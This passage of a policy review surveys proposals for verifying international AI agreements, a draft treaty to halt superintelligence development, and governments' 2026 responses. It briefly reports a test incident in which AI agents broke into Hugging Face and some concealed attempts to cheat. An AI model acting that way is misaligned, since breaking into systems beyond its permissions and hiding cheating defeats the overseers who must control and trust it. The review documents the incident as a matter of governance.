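| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices sample the data that passes between chips | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware |
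| Sensors | Meters show whether power use fits the declared work, and trusted computers rerun parts of it | The measurements are imprecise, and some technical problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
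| National intelligence | Each government uses its own agencies | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Each layer could in principle cover all four checks, so an agreement that used several would still work if one failed. But the three technical layers are not ready. Engineers still have to design or adapt taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, write software that can identify from their readings what a cluster of chips is doing, and build computing centres that both sides trust to analyse the results. Monitoring every chip closely could take millions of devices. If governments relied on the chips' own security features, they might have to replace the chips already in use, and replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

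The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential witnesses. But fewer people will need to know about such a project as AI does more of the work.

Verification could also expose companies' secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information and power in whoever runs it. Baker and colleagues are especially wary of chips that refuse to work without permission, because whoever grants the permission can also switch off a rival's computers. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step. They would also limit checks to large-scale computing, let both sides vet every device and use technology that shows whether a model passed a test without revealing the model. They decline to recommend developing better lie detectors, which would make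 interviews more reliable, because governments could easily abuse the detectors.

Even perfect checks would have limited value if the rules were poor. For example, inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a limit on a test that might not detect the danger. The checks would also become less effective over time, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the resources needed to reach a given capability. Baker and colleagues therefore think inspectors can use verification to monitor the newest capabilities while people prepare defences, but cannot use it to keep those capabilities scarce forever.

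### How soon could it work?

The Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) gives a more definite timeline. It finds that states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort.

They reach this conclusion despite four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
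- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

Under the Oxford proposal, the parties would protect secrets by building and guarding a neutral data centre together. When a company's computers ran a job, verified hardware would produce a short code tied to the exact data and software used. The code could come from security features that some AI chips already have or from new equipment in the network connecting the chips. The company would later send the same data and software, encrypted, to the neutral centre, which would use the code to confirm that nothing had changed, run the agreed tests and release only the results. If this worked, it would largely answer Trager's earlier worry about inspectors, because no person would need to see the model.

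Some agreements would be much easier to verify than others. States can already check a joint project, such as a shared laboratory, because they run it together and can see how it uses their money and chips. Rules on weapons and other mobile devices are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort, partly because no army wants a rival to look inside its weapons. An inspectorate could therefore monitor the data centres where a military trains its models and still know little about how its drones use them.

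Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, is less optimistic. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related mechanisms and rated how close each is to working. Governments can already inspect sites, monitor electricity use and control exports. But the tools that would matter most for a treaty, such as chips that count their own operations or cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, do not exist in a form that could withstand a hostile state. Ansari estimates that the most important ones are six to eight years away, or longer. Sometime between 2032 and 2036, chipmaking may become so widespread that nobody could require manufacturers to include them.

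The three studies disagree less than these dates suggest. All three accept that nobody could robustly verify a treaty on data-centre AI today, and Ansari, like Baker and colleagues, thinks it would often be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors could find.

Ansari and Harack's team differ most over whether verification has to wait for new chips. Ansari's timetable relies on an earlier estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take up to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four to spread. Harack and colleagues would avoid most of that delay by putting new equipment beside the chips, which they think could take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. They also say that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale. Their estimate of a "few years" is plausible but will remain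 unproven until someone builds a working system and attacks it, and those years begin only when governments start to pay for the work.

The two reports also differ on two smaller points. One of the two Oxford designs depends on the security features in existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect determined states to defeat those features. Baker and colleagues also treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as full layers of verification, whereas Harack and colleagues doubt that such evidence is reliable enough to support an agreement on its own. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports, so their points of agreement are not fully independent.

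Hidden chips may be a bigger problem than any of this hardware. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that most attention goes to monitoring chips whose location inspectors already know. But as inspectors have to worry about smaller amounts of compute, finding unknown chips is the first task to become unmanageable.

The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence agencies and legal powers could do much better. Still, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. An inspectorate would start with this gap in the records, which would probably grow with each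 year of delay.

### What would a halt require?

The rules discussed so far cover how companies develop and use frontier AI, whereas a halt would forbid them to make it more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, published it in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and the halt could last for decades.

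| Training compute | Rule under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit matches the figure Trager and colleagues used in 2023 as an example of where licensing might begin. The lower limit, 10^22 FLOP, would demand far more of inspectors because ten H100 chips could reach it in about a month. Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of chips running for several months, which is hundreds of times as much computation. The draft would therefore have governments find existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track every new one from the factory. People could keep using current models, so inspectors would also have to check that chips supposedly running an old model were not training a new one.

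A halt is easier to check than a system of tests and licences in one respect. If inspectors cannot tell what a known group of chips is doing, the parties can switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. A system of tests and licences has no such simple fallback, because it is meant to let development continue. However, switching off known chips does not address any that inspectors have not found.

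Limits on compute would also not be enough, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, which let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Regulators who require safety tests can respond by lowering the compute threshold for the tests. A halt that only limited compute would gradually fail, so the MIRI draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

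In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, one of the draft's lead authors, lists 28 possible measures for checking compliance with this ban. Five of them, such as having leaders condemn secret projects, are not really verification. The rest include auditors stationed inside AI companies, software that monitors researchers' work computers, international search warrants, reviews of papers before publication and sting operations. Some have precedents. American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any site, although none has ever done so. Scher warns that some of the 28 measures are not ready and that others may prove undesirable.

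Early research can require very little compute. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more compute and become easier to notice. The number of people to watch is also manageable, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher offers a speculative guess that a credible ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors tend to obey the law.

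Automating AI research makes compliance harder to check. Inspectors can interview human researchers, and those researchers can report their employers, but someone can copy an AI system that does research and run it in secret. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way.

Scher and colleagues believe their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. That seems optimistic for the research ban, because Scher's later paper leaves open which research would be illegal, and inspectors cannot look for violations until someone decides that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries would also give up useful capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative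 is worse. A government that considers extinction unlikely would have little reason to accept them, but might still agree to inspections of the largest data centres.

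## What have governments been willing to accept?

By December 2026, governments had agreed to share scientific assessments of AI and to keep talking about it. Leading American companies had accepted some audits and early testing, but only voluntarily. Outside the European Union, no government had accepted a binding international rule specifically on frontier AI.

### Shared science

Shared scientific assessment requires the least of states, because nobody has to act on the findings. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and it closely resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, whose 40 members come from all five UN regions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from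 the Brookings Institution in Washington, summarises the panel's first report, from July 2026. The panel found that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) double their capacity for software work every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. Its chairs declined to recommend policies, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

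The UN panel has been fairly quick, although Ho and colleagues thought smaller, less official panels might respond faster than a commission. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The panel published a brief about it on 21 September. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some had hidden their attempts to cheat, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel blamed neglected cybersecurity, as well as training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel's mandate excludes military AI.

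### Talks and declarations

Governments have been willing to meet and to sign statements, but they have done so in different groups.

| Forum in 2026 | Who took part | What came of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July | All 193 UN members | A second session in New York in May 2027 |
| Pax Silica, led by the United States | 24 signatories by June, including the EU | A non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
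| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China | 29 countries by July | An agreement to establish the organisation, probably in Shanghai |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November | Six countries and ten companies | Promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. If governments designed a universal institution today, it might therefore look more like Ho and colleagues' Collaborative, which would spread access to AI, than like a safety regulator.

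The White House adviser whom the United States sent to Geneva spoke mainly about adoption and growth. In September 2025, another White House official, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, notes that the two countries had held roughly the opposite positions two years earlier. China's own organisation has attracted no Western members. Experts speaking anonymously at a Brookings discussion in July thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments.

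The Paris Call comes closest to the safety rules that researchers want. But it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

Governments have also held a series of AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023 and has hosts lined up until 2028. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a July 2026 Oxford review by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, finds that the summits have grown but still rely on a makeshift secretariat and the host's preferred agenda. It recommends a lasting secretariat, technical meetings between summits and two tracks of participation. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*, one track would deal with high-stakes safety and the other with broader public interest issues.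 This is a modest request, and the Oxford group had already made it in early 2025.

### Testing and incident reports

Testing is more demanding, because companies have to show outsiders their models. In June 2026, an American executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licences. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not specify what the government should do in those 30 days beyond deciding whether the model is covered. A separate government centre has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

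On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the executives promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

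The audits could help an international certifier such as the IAIO, which would have no American regulator to rely on. But for now, the auditors report to the boards of the companies they audit. The signatories also disagree about whether to slow AI development. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

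Cross-border testing of AI models depends on the American government. On 11 October, the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). This was a gain for international oversight, but the administration could reinstate the block. After the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members similarly sought reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

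Two days after the block ended, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. The body would set standards for containing these systems during testing and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which would eventually be public. Developers would initially have to isolate these systems from outside networks.

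Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as signs of an existential risk. This is a weak objection to the proposal, since containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, objected more directly that the AI Act already deals with rogue AI systems. That may be true within the EU, but most frontier developers test their systems elsewhere.

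The registry is one of the least demanding proposals in this field, since it needs no inspectors or limit on compute. But it needs an agreed definition of an incident, and American states are only starting to coordinate theirs. It would also depend on companies to report their own failures voluntarily, unless governments required them to.

### Requests for binding rules

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks that is backed by independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI makers should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy,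 according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. The summit's call to action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). No state has yet accepted an obligation in response to either appeal.

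### Does progress need a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), argues that better summits would not solve the underlying problem. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has little reason to let a treaty constrain them. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose is meant to remove this second obstacle, but nobody has built one.

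They expect that rapid progress may come only when a crisis makes inaction too costly. They support this with three main cases.

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** hit all the major economies at once, and experts understood how it spread. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, known as Basel III.
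- **WannaCry**, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks. Internationally, the attack helped clarify norms but produced few new arrangements, because no institution had jurisdiction.
- **COVID-19** killed millions of people, but governments argued about its origin, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The later Pandemic Agreement left important commitments vague or non-binding.

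Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, experts already have authority, and institutions are ready to act. This is plausible, but they chose their cases for variety, so the cases cannot show how often crises lead to good rules. Among these cases, only the financial crisis produced strong international rules. They also mention the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, after which states agreed on binding nuclear safety conventions at the IAEA.

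The Hugging Face incident, which happened after the paper came out, only partly meets the paper's conditions. Cybersecurity experts have authority, but Bengio sees the incident as a warning about losing control of AI, while LeCun sees it as bad engineering. The harm was also limited and fell mainly on one company, so the Chinese government had little reason to feel that it shared the damage. No international body had the power to investigate.

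The response to the Hugging Face break-in so far looks most like the response to WannaCry. There has been a UN brief, a letter and much concern, but the new commitments are national or voluntary. It is hard to know how much of this the break-in caused, since the White House presented its accord as an answer to Americans' wider fears about AI. States adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, but they had adopted nothing comparable on AI about five months after the break-in became public. They might still act later, since the banking reforms also took years.

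Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before something worse happens. They recommend drafting agreements, giving national AI safety institutes formal roles in a crisis and setting up emergency channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. States agreed relatively quickly on the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol, because an American-led draft had been ready for years. On this view, a detailed proposal may be worth writing even if no government wants it today.

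### What could Washington and Beijing discuss?

In 2024, the US and Chinese governments agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for other subjects on which the two governments might make progress.

In April 2024, researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and company papers, and read them in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, then graded how far the two countries agreed.

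| Overlap | Risks | Governance methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Unreliable systems, too little transparency for users | Using AI to improve safety, consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, systems that are hard to interpret or fail in new conditions | External audits, licensing, model evaluations, adversarial testing, watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, controls on inputs, liability, pilot projects |

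The overlap is strongest on measures that would commit governments to little. It is moderate on licensing and audits, which the IAIO would rely on, and close to its weakest on controls on inputs, which makes Belfield's chip agreement look less achievable. Even a moderate score can hide an important difference. In American documents, the concern is whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical weapon, while a Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A Chinese draft standard mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft omitted them. Both sides worry about the theft of model weights, which may be a good topic for technical talks.

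The study is already dated, because most of the American passages came from the executive branch, especially President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Similar wording also does not show that either government would accept the same rule, let alone allow the other to check its compliance.

Unofficial contacts have been more durable. China Focus's essay describes twelve rounds of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University since 2019, which produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Experts at the Brookings discussion in July doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. They suggested that the two countries work together on responding to incidents involving downloadable models and on reporting AI risks in finance. Both ideas are narrower than anything Ho and colleagues proposed, and neither would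 require a government to slow its companies down.

### Clubs or universal bodies?

If the two leading powers will not agree, other countries can start with a club, a small group of aligned states that sets rules for its members and may admit others later. Trager and colleagues say the IAIO could start this way, and its trade restrictions would give outsiders a reason to adopt the rules and join. FATF has influenced countries beyond its full members, which suggests that a club's rules can spread.

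A universal body has more legitimacy, and it can include the countries where the next dangerous developer might appear. It can also give poorer states a say. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that after 2008, developing countries had to live with financial rules they had little part in writing. But universal bodies usually work by consensus, which tends to weaken the text of their agreements. Consistent with this, Poirier and Hoffman find that larger forums seem to produce weaker treaties.

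Clubs did not clearly do better in 2026, however. The Paris Call was vague even though it involved only six countries. Pax Silica and China's organisation are both selective in practice, but they promote supply chains and access to AI and do not set safety rules. A small group can agree on strict rules faster only if its members want them. Experts at the Brookings discussion also worried that Pax Silica and China's organisation could split AI governance into an American and a Chinese camp.

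A safety club would have the most leverage if the United States joined, because American companies hold a large share of compute. Without the United States, members' main leverage would be access to their own markets, and they would risk losing access to the best models. With it, the club could put pressure on smaller countries but would still have little influence over China. The case for a club is therefore strongest for rules that are useful even if rivals ignore them, such as containment during tests. It is weaker for a limit on capabilities, because each leading power would want the other to be bound too.

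### How would a limit end?

A government is more likely to accept such a limit if it knows how the limit could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among NATO's members and China to cap the compute used to train a model. The cap would be less restrictive than the halt in MIRI's draft, because companies could keep improving their models through better algorithms and data. The parties would raise the cap in steps as the risks fell.

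The parties would first have to agree on what the cap is for. One government may fear AI that escapes human control, another engineered pandemics and a third mass unemployment, and each would want to lift the cap at a different point. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that lists specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. These treaties mostly set out how a single country can leave.

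Finke rates several possible conditions by whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave states, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

| Condition for ending or loosening the cap | Tracks risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
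| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The condition that best tracks risk is also hard to define, so Finke recommends imposing the cap first and working out the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions that must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

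A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built is about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

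The plan assumes that the signatories already fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which is far from how Washington was acting in 2026. It also favors any party that wants the cap to end, because that party could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait out the five years while its companies prepared to expand. Finke suggests that moving to the next phase could require only some of the signatories to agree. That would make a veto harder, but the United States and China would probably each insist that their own agreement be required.
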